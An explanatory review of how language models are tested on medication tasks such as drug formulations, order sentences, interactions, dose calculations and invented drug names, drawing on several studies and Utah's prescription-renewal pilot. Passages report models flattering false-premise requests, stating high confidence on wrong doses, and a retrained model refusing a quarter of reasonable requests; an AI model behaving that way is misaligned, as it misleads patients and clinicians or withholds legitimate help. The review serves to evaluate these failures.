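# Testing language models that recommend medications before they are used in patient care

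## How a drug order is made and checked, and where language models come in

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on them. Patients ask these programs about their medicines, doctors use them to look up doses, and in the US state of Utah a chatbot renews prescriptions. Pharmacists and other researchers argue that a model should pass a public benchmark before anyone relies on it for this work. A benchmark is a fixed set of medication tasks with a scoring rule and reference answers that clinicians have written or checked. The choice of tasks depends on what a drug order contains and who already checks it before the patient takes the drug.

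### The parts of an order

A drug order is an instruction to give a patient a drug. A full order states the drug, the formulation (the form and strength in which a manufacturer sells it), the dose as a number and a unit, the route, the frequency and the reason. For example, an order for cefepime, an antibiotic that hospitals use against serious infections, might be "cefepime, powder for injection, 2 g, intravenously, every 8 hours, for pneumonia". Prescribers usually write a shorter version, such as "cefepime 2 g IV q8h", which pharmacists call the order sentence or sig.

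An error in any one part of the order can hurt the patient. Writing milligrams instead of grams would give the patient a thousandth of the intended dose, and writing "every 24 hours" instead of "every 8 hours" would cut the daily amount from 6 g to 2 g. The pharmacist also needs to know the reason for the order to tell whether the dose is right, because a mild urinary infection needs less cefepime than pneumonia does.

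Formulation errors are harder to spot. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues had pharmacists check order sentences written by the model GPT-4o. One order was for the antidepressant bupropion, 150 mg by mouth twice daily. The pharmacists marked it wrong because the model had chosen the immediate-release form, which patients take three or four times a day and which has no 150 mg tablet. The same dose and schedule would have been correct for the sustained-release tablet. Another order gave the blood pressure drug hydralazine twice daily, but patients need it at least three or four times a day.

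The right numbers also depend on the patient and can change within a day. Healthy kidneys remove most of a cefepime dose from the body. When the kidneys fail, the drug builds up and can cause confusion and seizures, so the dose has to come down. Under the US labelling, 2 g every 8 hours becomes 2 g every 12 hours as kidney function worsens, then 2 g every 24 hours, and 1 g every 24 hours in the most severe failure. If the team then starts continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood round the clock, the machine also removes cefepime. Henry and colleagues point out that the dose should then go up again, even though the patient still has kidney failure. A prescriber who leaves the reduced dose in place undertreats the infection.

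The same paper gives two more reasons why the number in an order means little without knowledge of the drug. The risk of cefepime's toxic effect on the nervous system rises with the dose, but the risk of an allergic reaction to it does not. Also, 2 g of cefepime every 24 hours is in the low to middle part of its dose range, while 600 mg of linezolid, another antibiotic, every 12 hours is at the upper end of its own range, even though the dose is smaller.

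### The checks between the order and the patient

In a hospital, the prescriber, usually a doctor, makes the first check by weighing the diagnosis, the laboratory results and the patient's other drugs. The prescriber then types the order into a computerized order entry system, which checks it against fixed rules about maximum doses, recorded allergies, known drug-drug interactions (where one drug changes the effect or safety of another) and sometimes kidney function. If the order breaks a rule, the system shows an alert. Prescribers can override most alerts and often do, since many concern risks that hardly matter for that patient. Next, a pharmacist reviews the order against the patient's record and either releases the drug or calls the prescriber. Finally, a nurse at the bedside checks the patient, drug, dose, route and time against the order, often with a barcode scanner.

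These checks catch different mistakes. A maximum-dose rule will stop an order for 20 g of cefepime, but it will allow 1 g every 24 hours for a patient who started continuous dialysis this morning, because that dose is too low rather than too high. The nurse's scanner confirms only that the bag matches the order, even if the order is wrong. In the dialysis case, the patient's safety therefore depends mostly on the prescriber and the pharmacist. Outside hospital, no nurse makes a final check, and the community pharmacist often has neither the diagnosis nor the blood results.

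Errors still get through. In a 2021 economic analysis in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Elliott and colleagues estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, counting every stage from prescribing to giving the drug. Most had little or no potential for harm, but they estimated that avoidable harm from drugs caused or contributed to 1,708 deaths a year. The figures come from a model that pools older studies, so they are more useful as a guide to scale than as a count of cases.

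Pharmacists do more than check individual orders. In comprehensive medication management, they review all of a patient's drugs together for need, effect, safety and fit with the patient's condition. Critically ill patients take an average of 13 to 20 drugs at a time, according to Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance*. Thirteen drugs make 78 possible pairs to check for interactions, and twenty make 190. The pharmacist also has to consider whether each drug still suits the patient's kidneys. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that critical care pharmacists reduce adverse drug events, meaning harm from drugs, by 70%. If that figure is roughly right, much of the safety of the current process depends on the pharmacist's judgement, and a model that takes over part of the process has to match it.

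This kind of judgement is hard to test. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers testing models on diagnosis have mostly used structured problems with clearly right and wrong answers. In medication management, several courses of action may be appropriate, so two good pharmacists can choose different but defensible regimens for the same patient. The clinician weighs known risks against known benefits and decides together with the patient.

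### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It learns to compute these probabilities by training on a very large body of text, and on its own it does not look up doses. It can therefore write a correctly formatted order sentence with a tablet strength that no manufacturer sells. Researchers call a confident false statement like this a hallucination.

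The picking step usually involves chance, and this is why the same question can bring different answers. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how the scores become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all candidate tokens j.

Suppose each phrase is a single token, for simplicity, and a model at *T* = 1 gives "twice daily" a probability of 0.6 and "three times daily" 0.4. Someone who asks five times has only about a 9% chance of getting the same answer each time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "twice daily" rises to 0.69. Close to zero, the model picks it almost every time. This makes the answers more consistent but no more correct, since the model will repeat "twice daily" even if it is wrong. A second setting, top P, limits the draw to the most probable tokens; at 1.0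 it excludes none.

Henry and colleagues left both settings at their default of 1.0. They gave GPT-4o each of 83 drug lists five times and asked whether two of the drugs interacted. On 33 lists, the model gave more than one answer. This variation matters because a clinician at a bedside typically asks only once. Yang and colleagues ran the same 219 exam questions through ChatGPT-4 five times, and its overall accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%, but that range doesn't show whether the model gave the same answer to a given question each time.

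Developers can make a model rely less on what it learned in training by giving it outside text along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the text may come from a web search or a chosen collection, such as a drug reference. The model then answers using a passage that ideally contains the right dose, but the search can retrieve the wrong page, and the model can misapply the right one. In the interaction tests by Henry and colleagues, a single web search helped GPT-4o find real interactions but also made it report more interactions that did not exist. A drug reference also contains no information about the individual patient. For example, a page on cefepime gives the dose for continuous dialysis, but a person or another system has to tell the model that the patient has started it.

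### Three uses in late 2026

An error in a model's answer matters more when fewer of the usual checks follow it. When a patient asks for advice, there may be none. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened a health feature to US users on July 23, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that answers draw on them. This may supply some of the missing facts about the patient, but it does not add a pharmacist's check before the patient acts on the answer. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a lawsuit over such advice. A family alleges that ChatGPT coached a user to stop taking her epilepsy drug before she died. The report of a lawsuit cannot establish what caused the death.

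When a language model only advises a clinician, the usual steps for making and checking a drug order all remain in place, at least formally. Hughes (2026) reported on December 4, in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, that OpenEvidence, whose software answers doctors' clinical questions, now offers US hospitals free integration with their electronic patient records. Doximity sells clinicians a tool that verifies doses. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes computer-use agents, programs that operate other healthcare software, which the company added to its hospital product in November. The risk is that the clinician accepts a wrong answer and the later checks miss it. Pharmacy researchers found a dangerously high dose among OpenEvidence's errors, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers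 Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

The third use is drafting or renewing the order itself, where the software does work that the law otherwise reserves for a prescriber. Utah has allowed software to renew prescriptions since January 2026, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days a drug that a licensed professional has already prescribed, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

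*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes how Doctronic's chatbot renews a prescription. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. In July, those doctors still reviewed every order, but the company expected to move soon to full automation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians are meant to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than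 600.

Renewing a prescription may not be easy to do safely, even though a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. The cefepime example suggests why: an order that was right when it was written can become wrong without changing. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that the blood thinners on Doctronic's list become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Other drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic concluded that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," and they found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

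### The case for a test, and what it leaves open

Henry and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o in the summer of 2025, see a "clear need for clinically relevant, transparent benchmarks" for medication advice from language models. They note that clinicians have to meet known standards, such as graduate degrees and board certification. Predictive models, such as those that estimate whether an order is unsafe, are judged by their positive predictive value (the share of flagged orders that really are unsafe) and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged orders that really are safe). They write that language models have not been held to comparable clinical rigour, and will not become safe enough for the bedside without an automated way to measure the accuracy of their recommendations. They also cite a call by US Food and Drug Administration officials for outside bodies to do more of this assessment.

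GPT-4o is an old model by now, but even a much better model would need the test, because its makers would otherwise have no way to show a hospital that it was better. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania takes a similar view of the Utah case, telling Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. He compared the present situation to medicine in the early twentieth century, before schools and boards had agreed on national standards for training and licensing.

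The comparison is imperfect. A board certificate reflects years of supervised practice as well as an examination, and its holder can lose their licence. Predictive values suit a system that flags orders, but it is not obvious what they would measure in a system that writes them. Models have taken examinations, including the multiple-choice questions that Yang and colleagues used, but such questions list the right answer among three wrong ones, and a person writing a cefepime order has no such list.

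The result therefore depends heavily on how the test is designed. Someone has to decide the right answers, which is easy for a question about which strengths bupropion comes in but contentious for a patient on fifteen drugs. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. On that view, clinicians who write the answers are also judging a competitor. The test's designers also have to decide whether an unapproved abbreviation counts the same as an underdose of hydralazine. They then need a human score for comparison, which would differ between a pharmacy student, an experienced pharmacist and the hospital's full chain of checks.

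Doctronic has said publicly that its system agrees with human doctors 97% of the time. Nonalgorithmic notes that this figure comes from the company itself. In November, the state was only then reviewing the company's results, with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

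## Tests of single steps: drug names, formulations, doses and order sentences

A tester can check one part of a drug order at a time, for example by giving a model a drug's name and asking which tablets exist. These tasks leave out most of what makes prescribing hard, but testers can check many of the answers in a reference book. If a model gets them wrong, a hospital has little reason to trust it with a patient's whole case. Henry and colleagues ran three of these tests on GPT-4o, covering formulations, order sentences and interactions. Other groups have tested doses and drug names, in some cases on newer models.

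### Which products exist

For the formulation test, Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list every formulation sold in the United States for each of 290 drugs, using a new session for each drug. They included a few sample entries in the prompt, such as "200 mg tablet", and told the model to write nothing but the list. The reference answers came from Lexidrug, a commercial drug reference. The drugs had 2,088 formulations in total, or about seven each.

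GPT-4o gave a complete and correct list of formulations for 138 drugs, or 47.6% (the paper's abstract has 49%). On average, it left out 1.23 formulations per drug and made up 1.14. It made at most one error on 185 drugs and five or more on 39. Drugs with fewer than five formulations averaged 0.79 errors, and those with more than ten averaged 6.08. Longer lists allow more errors, so the error rate per formulation may differ much less than these averages do.

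The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 65.6% (1,369 of 2,088 formulations), which looks too low. GPT-4o listed 2,057 formulations, of which 330 did not exist, leaving about 1,727 real ones. Reaching 1,369 requires also subtracting the 358 formulations that the model left out, even though they were never on its lists. By the paper's own counts, GPT-4o found about 83% of the real formulations, and about 84% of what it listed was real. The same answers can therefore score 48%, 66% or 83%, depending on the scoring method.

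Even the best of these results would cause problems in practice. If roughly one in six listed products does not exist, pharmacists will regularly have to phone prescribers about products that nobody makes. Omissions do less harm, since a patient can usually take another form of the drug.

### From a drug's name to an order

In a smaller test of order sentences, Henry and colleagues showed GPT-4o five worked examples, each with a drug name, a correct order sentence and the same order written out in full. They then gave it 38 other drug names, one at a time, and asked for both versions. Two board-certified pharmacists found 25 orders (65.8%) free of any error, six with a drug error and eight with a poor or non-standard abbreviation. With only 38 orders, the 95% confidence interval around 65.8% runs from about 50% to 79%.

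The typical error was to give one formulation the dosing schedule of another. For diltiazem, a drug for high blood pressure and chest pain, GPT-4o wrote "Diltiazem 60 mg PO BID", meaning 60 mg by mouth twice daily. The pharmacists read this as the immediate-release tablet, which patients take four times a day. A patient who followed the order would get 120 mg a day instead of 240 mg, with long gaps after each dose wore off. The same order would have been right for the 12-hour extended-release form. The bupropion order had the same problem. Text about diltiazem contains both schedules, often without naming the formulation, which may be why a model mixes them up.

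In another order, for the diarrhoea treatment diphenoxylate with atropine, GPT-4o wrote a dose of 5 mg/0.05 mg but a quantity of "1 T", for one tablet. Each tablet contains 2.5 mg/0.025 mg, so the stated dose takes two. Anyone reading the order has to guess whether the dose or the tablet count is right. The order also allowed the drug "as needed" without giving the reason.

The six drug errors differ widely in how much they could harm a patient. One error, writing "1 puff" instead of "1 inhalation" for a dry powder inhaler, counts the same as another that halved the daily dose of diltiazem. Most of the abbreviation errors are milder. GPT-4o used "OU" for both eyes and "SC" for an injection under the skin, both of which the Institute for Safe Medication Practices advises against. It also made up "QIDAC", which would mean four times daily with meals, though few people eat four meals a day.

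A doctor given only the word "diltiazem" would ask what it was for and who would take it, but GPT-4o could not, which is a weakness of this test. Having pharmacists judge each order by hand, instead of matching it to a single reference, partly makes up for this. The diltiazem and diphenoxylate orders would be wrong or unclear for almost any patient. The hydralazine order is less clear-cut because some prescribers do give the drug twice a day, and a different pair of pharmacists might have accepted that order.

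Leaving patient details out of the prompt can make the score too low or too high. GPT-4o might have chosen the right form of bupropion if the prompt had included a diagnosis. An order that suits a healthy adult passes the test even though it could harm someone with failing kidneys. The 65.8% therefore measures whether the model can write a standard order, but does not estimate how many orders would be safe on a ward.

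### Interactions, with and without a web search

The interaction test gave the model more context. Each of the 83 lists contained three to six drugs, with full instructions for each. A list had at most one interacting pair, and the model had to name it or answer "No interaction". The reference answers came from the Lexicomp interaction checker, software that rates interactions by what the clinician should do about them. The researchers ran the test five times using only the model's training and five times with a single web search. On average, the model answered 54.7% correctly without the search and 69.2% with it.

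The whole gain came from lists that contained an interaction:

| Lexicomp rating | Lists | Right in all five runs, no search | Right in all five runs, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (monitor the patient) | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| D (consider changing treatment) | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| X (avoid the combination) | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| No interaction | 24 | 15 | 2 |

The median share of correct answers rose from 0% to 100% on the C lists but fell from 100% to 40% on the lists without an interaction.

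The most likely reason is that web searches seldom find evidence that two drugs are safe together. Most pages about a pair of drugs are written to warn about it. A list of six drugs also contains 15 pairs, so there are many chances to find a warning. Henry and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the drop, because the question's wording hints at an interaction and models tend to give the answer the user seems to want. But sycophancy alone cannot explain it, because the question was the same with and without the search.

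Some of the difference may also come from the model itself, because the version with search was a separate model, gpt-4o-search-preview. Drug references also disagree on some interactions. GPT-4o may sometimes have found a genuine warning online that Lexicomp does not include, and the scoring would count that as a false alarm.

The search helps overall only if enough of the lists contain an interaction. In this test, 59 of the 83 did, or 71%. Among those, the search raised the number that GPT-4o got right every time from 18 to 43. Among the other 24, it cut the number from 15 to 2. If the same rates held elsewhere, GPT-4o would get fewer lists right every time with the search than without it wherever fewer than about 56% of lists contained an interaction. A clinic with many healthy patients on two or three drugs could easily fall below that.

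Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, asked models to spot medical statements that are false because of small changes in wording. A strong model scored 91% when it had a passage that showed whether the statement was true, but 35% with a wrong passage, which was worse than with no passage at all. Having the right source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The University of Wisconsin School of Pharmacy lists misread research among the errors its researchers found in OpenEvidence.

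### Why similar text can be a dangerous order

Pharmacists cannot read thousands of orders every time a company updates a model. The easiest way to check the orders automatically is to score how similar the model's text is to the reference text. Henry and colleagues report several such scores alongside their counts of right and wrong answers. For drug orders, however, a dangerous answer can score higher than a safe one.

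ROUGE-1, which comes from research on automatic summaries, counts the words that two texts share. Recall is the shared words divided by the words in the reference, and precision is the shared words divided by the words in the answer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as:

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

If the reference is "warfarin 5 mg PO daily", an order for a common blood thinner, the answer "warfarin 50 mg PO daily" scores 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.80 because four of its five words match. That answer is a tenfold overdose that could make the patient bleed to death. The answer "warfarin 5 mg by mouth once a day" means the same as the reference but scores 2 × 3 / 13 = 0.46, because only "warfarin", "5" and "mg" match among its eight words.

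Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, does no better. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, researchers can divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. The overdose needs one extra zero in 23 characters and scores 0.96, while the safe paraphrase scores about 0.52. A third method, cosine similarity on TF-IDF vectors, gives more weight to rare words but still compares doses only as text.

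Similarity scores can also misjudge the short answers in the interaction test. If the correct answer is "warfarin and aspirin" and the model writes "aspirin and warfarin", it scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1 but only 0.33 on ROUGE-L, a variant that rewards words in the same order. The wrong pair "warfarin and metformin" scores 0.67 on both. This may explain why Henry and colleagues found that, with the web search, the share of correct answers rose by 14.5 percentage points but the average edit similarity rose only from 51.6% to 55.1%. The model may often have named the right pair in the other order.

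People also find near-identical text hard to judge. Kwok and colleagues created 646 false medical statements, each paired with a true one in almost the same words (median ROUGE-L 0.95). Expert clinicians trying to detect the false statements reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false statements) of 53.3%, close to what guessing would give. A person skimming the output is therefore a weak substitute for a proper scoring rule.

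A better rule breaks the answer into fields and sets a standard of correctness for each. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different task, in which models copy photographs of handwritten Indian prescriptions into a structured record. It scores free text with a form of edit distance, so a small misspelling lowers the score only slightly, but it gives no credit for a near miss on outcomes that bear on safety. It compares active ingredients as a set, so their order in a combination drug does not matter, and each record lists the alternative names that count as correct.

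The benchmark also counts fabrications at three levels of severity, with invented drugs and wrong active ingredients at the top and made-up administrative details at the bottom. No model came first on all four measures: correctness, fabrication, attempts at hard-to-read fields and robustness.

A model loses credit for leaving a field blank if the handwriting is blurred but the human annotators could read it. This scoring choice is debatable, because a pharmacist who cannot read a drug name phones the doctor rather than guessing. The penalty may push developers towards models that guess, although a wrong guess also loses credit.

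### Doses that follow from a rule

A model may correctly describe how a drug works and still get the dose wrong, so Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave dosage and administration its own dataset in their Chinese medication benchmark, separate from those on mechanisms of action, interactions and three other topics. Some doses require judgement, but others can be calculated and checked with a formula.

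The second kind of test is to work out the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic. Too much of the drug in the blood can cause seizures and stop the heart, and the limit is lower when a doctor mixes two anaesthetics. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* reports how ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini did on ten such problems. ChatGPT answered all ten and exceeded the safe maximum in nine, by 198% on average, so its doses were about three times the limit. In one problem with a mixture, the maximum was 40 mg of lidocaine, but both ChatGPT and Copilot answered 270 mg.

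Gemini gave figures for only three of the problems, and two of those were too high. It gave no precise doses and advised consulting a medical professional. A tester who counted only unsafe answers would rank Gemini far ahead of ChatGPT, even though Gemini left most of the questions unanswered. Testers therefore have to decide how to score refusals in a dose test.

Hospital staff routinely give potassium to patients whose blood level is low, and choosing the dose seems to call for a similar calculation. MedAgentBench, a benchmark for AI agents that work in patient records, includes a task in which the agent doses potassium by a single rule. If the rule were 10 milliequivalents (mEq) by mouth for every 0.1 mEq per litre below 3.5, a patient at 3.0 would get 50 mEq. That dose could cause a fatal heart rhythm in a patient with kidney failure, whose body cannot clear the excess. If the patient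 also lacks magnesium, the potassium level may not recover until staff replace the magnesium too.

*Don't stop the heart* criticizes MedAgentBench for leaving out this complexity, and notes that potassium has been used in lethal injections. A panel of clinicians wrote dosing principles and 20 cases. The researchers ran each case three times through OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, with and without the principles. They asked for the target level, dose, route, timing of blood tests and any other treatment the patient needed. They also asked for the model's confidence and its assessment of the case's complexity.

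GPT-5-chat got 45% of its answers right without the principles and 65% with them. Errors fell from 165 to 104, and the potential harm also fell. Most of the errors concerned the dose and the other treatments, which are the hardest parts to cover with a single rule. About a third of the answers were still wrong when the model had the dosing guidance. Lack of knowledge cannot account for all of those errors, so a better reference text would probably not be enough.

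The model reported high confidence in every response, although it rated about four in five cases as highly complex. Clinicians therefore cannot use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

The reference answers were also open to dispute. The researchers showed the cases to 54 clinicians, who agreed strongly or somewhat with the recommended management in 66.8% of their evaluations. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be answers that another competent clinician would accept, so its 65% accuracy is weaker evidence against it. The two percentages measure different things, however, and do not show that GPT-5-chat performs as well as a clinician.

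### Invented drugs and false questions

All the tests so far use sensible questions about real drugs. But patients and tired doctors sometimes misspell a drug's name or start from a false belief, and a safe model has to notice. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell fabricated medications from real ones. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported that models mistook the names of Pokémon, the cartoon creatures, for real drugs in medication lists.

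Mo and colleagues studied why a model might accept a drug that does not exist. Drug names contain standard parts, called affixes, that indicate the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics related to penicillin. The researchers attached real affixes to made-up stems, producing names such as "dimicillin", and also created completely nonsensical names, such as "dimiglimto". They then asked ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, what each drug was. In the multiple-choice version, one option was that the drug did not exist.

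The models chose the definition that matched the affix much more readily for names like "dimicillin" than for pure nonsense. In the multiple-choice test, larger models did this more than smaller ones. Models tended to accept even "tablecillin", which is made from an everyday word. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more cautious but slightly worse at recognizing real drugs.

A pharmacist would also guess that "dimicillin" was an antibiotic. Inferring a drug's class from its name is useful because some new drugs arrive after a model's training has ended. Presenting the guess as fact is dangerous, and Mo and colleagues found that the models rarely indicated that they were relying on the affix. A fair test would accept an answer stating that the name is unfamiliar but resembles that of a penicillin.

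The same shortcut affects real drugs. To measure it, Mo and colleagues compared the probability *p* that a model gives to the correct definition under different versions of a name. In the formula, "real" is the actual name, "affix" has an invented stem with the real affix, and "nonsense" has neither part:

affix score = (p(affix) − p(nonsense)) / (p(real) − p(nonsense))

If the probabilities are 0.90 for the real name, 0.75 with only the affix and 0.15 for nonsense, the affix score is (0.75 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.80. The affix alone therefore produces four fifths of the increase in probability that the real name produces over nonsense. The researchers averaged these scores over ten variants of each name and computed the same kind of score for the stem and for the two parts together. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, relied mainly on the affix for 206 of 653 real drugs. For another 250,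 it could not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense.

A model can rely on a shortcut like this without lowering its score on simple questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave the highest probability to the right definition for about 93% of the drugs in the affix group, because the affix reveals the drug's class. But drugs with the same affix can need different dosing. Cefepime and ceftriaxone share the beginning "cef-", yet doctors have to reduce the dose of cefepime when the kidneys fail and usually don't have to change the dose of ceftriaxone. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes apply facts about one drug to another with the same affix.

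Their results also show why a test needs some false items. They asked whether models would treat a drug as real when answering questions about its use. For 474 of the 653 drugs, Meditron3-7B, a small model tuned on medical text, did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. It still scored 91% on those drugs because it accepted almost everything, so it would have looked excellent on a test that contained only real drugs.

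Models fail in a related way when a request about real drugs rests on a false premise. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, for example, so a request to explain why one is safer should be refused or corrected. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models requests of this kind for 50 pairs of generic and brand names. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50. Llama3-70B did best, refusing 21. Earlier work by the same group had shown that all five models could match such names almost perfectly, so they complied despite having the information needed to refuse. A patient misled into thinking that acetaminophen and Tylenol are different drugs might take both and damage their liver.

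The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and asked them to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. A hospital should therefore test a model with the same instructions it will use in practice, because a score under different instructions may have little value.

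Further training also helped. After training on 300 examples of false requests with clear refusals, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a retrained Llama3-8B complied with 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but refusing a quarter of reasonable requests would be a serious fault in a busy clinic.

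### Newer models and older software

Most of the worst results come from models that companies have since replaced. The later studies did not repeat the formulation and order-sentence tests, so they cannot show how much newer models have improved on those tasks. Some weaknesses persisted in models newer than GPT-4o. GPT-5-chat made many dosing errors on the potassium cases, and the models that accepted invented drugs included some from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families. The potassium study is the only one of these that tested a GPT-5 model on patient cases, and it used only 20 cases.

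A more basic objection is that hospitals already own software that does some of these tasks. Such software supplied the reference answers for two of the three GPT-4o experiments. A pharmacist can look up which bupropion tablets exist in Lexidrug, and the anaesthetic limits need only a formula and a calculator. On this view, testing whether a language model has memorized a drug database is irrelevant, because nobody should rely on what it has memorized.

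The objection is right about how to build a system, but patients and doctors already ask language models these questions directly, so they need to know how often the answers are wrong. The claim that the older software makes no errors also needs qualifying. The Lexicomp checker would score 100% on the interaction test because its own results were the answer key. Another company's checker would probably give different results for some lists, and neither could read a handwritten prescription or a note about a patient's magnesium.

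If a developer connects a model to a drug database, the two need to be tested together. The model still has to query the database when needed, send it the right drug and formulation, and copy the result into the order unchanged. In the diltiazem case, the database would hold correct schedules for both the immediate-release and the 12-hour form, but the model could still pick the wrong one.

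## How clinicians write and check the reference answers

Henry and colleagues copied the reference answers for their formulation and interaction tests from commercial drug references. Blotske, Zhao, Henry and colleagues (2025) took the interaction ratings for a larger benchmark of 750 scenarios from Lexidrug and had three board-certified clinical pharmacists review every one, as described in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*.

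### Building an interaction benchmark

Lexidrug rates drug interactions as A, B, C, D or X. A means no known interaction, and B means an interaction that needs no action. C, D and X, the ratings used in the GPT-4o interaction test, run from monitoring the patient to avoiding the combination. Blotske and colleagues used these categories in three formats, with 250 scenarios in each.

In the two-drug format, half the pairs interact and half have no known interaction. The prompt proposes a category for the pair, and the model answers whether that category is correct. Each pair appears twice, once with its true category and once with a random wrong one, which makes 500 questions. In the three-drug format, the model chooses which of two candidate drugs interacts with a third. In the list format, it must find the one interacting pair among four to six drugs.

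The three pharmacists reviewed the scenarios independently and settled disagreements by consensus. Blotske and colleagues do not report how often the pharmacists disagreed, how many Lexidrug ratings they changed, or whether they could see the rating while judging a pair. People tend to accept an answer they can already see, so "clinician-annotated" can mean anything from a fresh judgement to a quick confirmation of the Lexidrug rating.

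No scenario uses a category B pair. Pharmacists probably disagree most about the mildest interactions, so leaving them out makes the reference answers more reliable. It also makes the test easier than reviewing a real medication list, where a model has to tell trivial interactions from important ones.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B and Meta's LLaMA3-70B, all of which are now old. They ran every prompt nine times at a temperature of 0.7. In the first two formats, the model answered A or B, and the researchers shuffled which answer each letter stood for between runs so that a tendency to choose A would not improve a model's results.

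They also measured self-consistency, which they define as the share of runs on a case in which the model gives the correct answer. The name is a little misleading, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in every run scores zero. The table shows accuracy, with self-consistency in brackets.

| Format | Accuracy by guessing | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs | 50% | 61.0% (41.6%) | 50.1% (31.0%) | 59.8% (43.0%) |
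| Three drugs | 50% | 86.6% (86.6%) | 84.9% (84.9%) | 81.5% (81.5%) |
| Four to six drugs | 7–17% | 71.3% (71.2%) | 80.0% (80.0%) | 68.6% (68.8%) |

MedGemma found the interacting pair in 80% of the lists but did no better than chance at judging categories. It seems that the model can identify which drugs interact, but not how serious the interaction is by Lexidrug's rating.

Blotske and colleagues conclude that performance generally falls as the number of drugs grows. Their figures support this less than they appear to, because guessing succeeds much more often with two options than with a list. If a model answers a share *k* of cases correctly without guessing and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2 with two options and k + (1 − k)/6 with a list of four drugs, which contains six pairs. On that assumption, *k* was 70% for MedGemma in the two-option, three-drug format and 76%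 in the lists. For LLaMA3-70B it was 63% and 62%. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly got worse, from 73% to 66%. Comparing four-drug lists with six-drug lists would test the claim more directly.

The missed interactions are serious either way. They include the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim given with spironolactone, which can raise potassium to a dangerous level, and the blood thinner enoxaparin given with the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, which can cause bleeding.

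### Mistakes that the pharmacists' review could not catch

The paper's results are inconsistent in several places. In the three-drug format, LLaMA3-70B has an accuracy of 81.5% with a 95% confidence interval of 93.2% to 98.4%. The interval should contain the estimate, because the researchers computed it by resampling the same cases that produced the estimate. The model's intervals for categories C, D and X also exclude their estimates. If the intervals are right and the estimates are wrong, LLaMA3-70B came first in this format instead of last.

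Blotske and colleagues say in their abstract that GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model on both the three-drug questions and the medication lists, but in their results MedGemma leads on the lists by almost nine percentage points. A hospital that relied on the abstract to choose a model for checking a patient's medication list would pick the less accurate one.

The methods define self-consistency as the share of correct runs for each case, but a note to the results defines it as the share of cases with all nine runs correct. Averaged over all cases, the first measure equals accuracy. The three-drug and list results fit this definition, since their self-consistency and accuracy are almost identical, but the two-drug results fit only the second. The high self-consistency on lists therefore adds no information about stability beyond what accuracy already provides.

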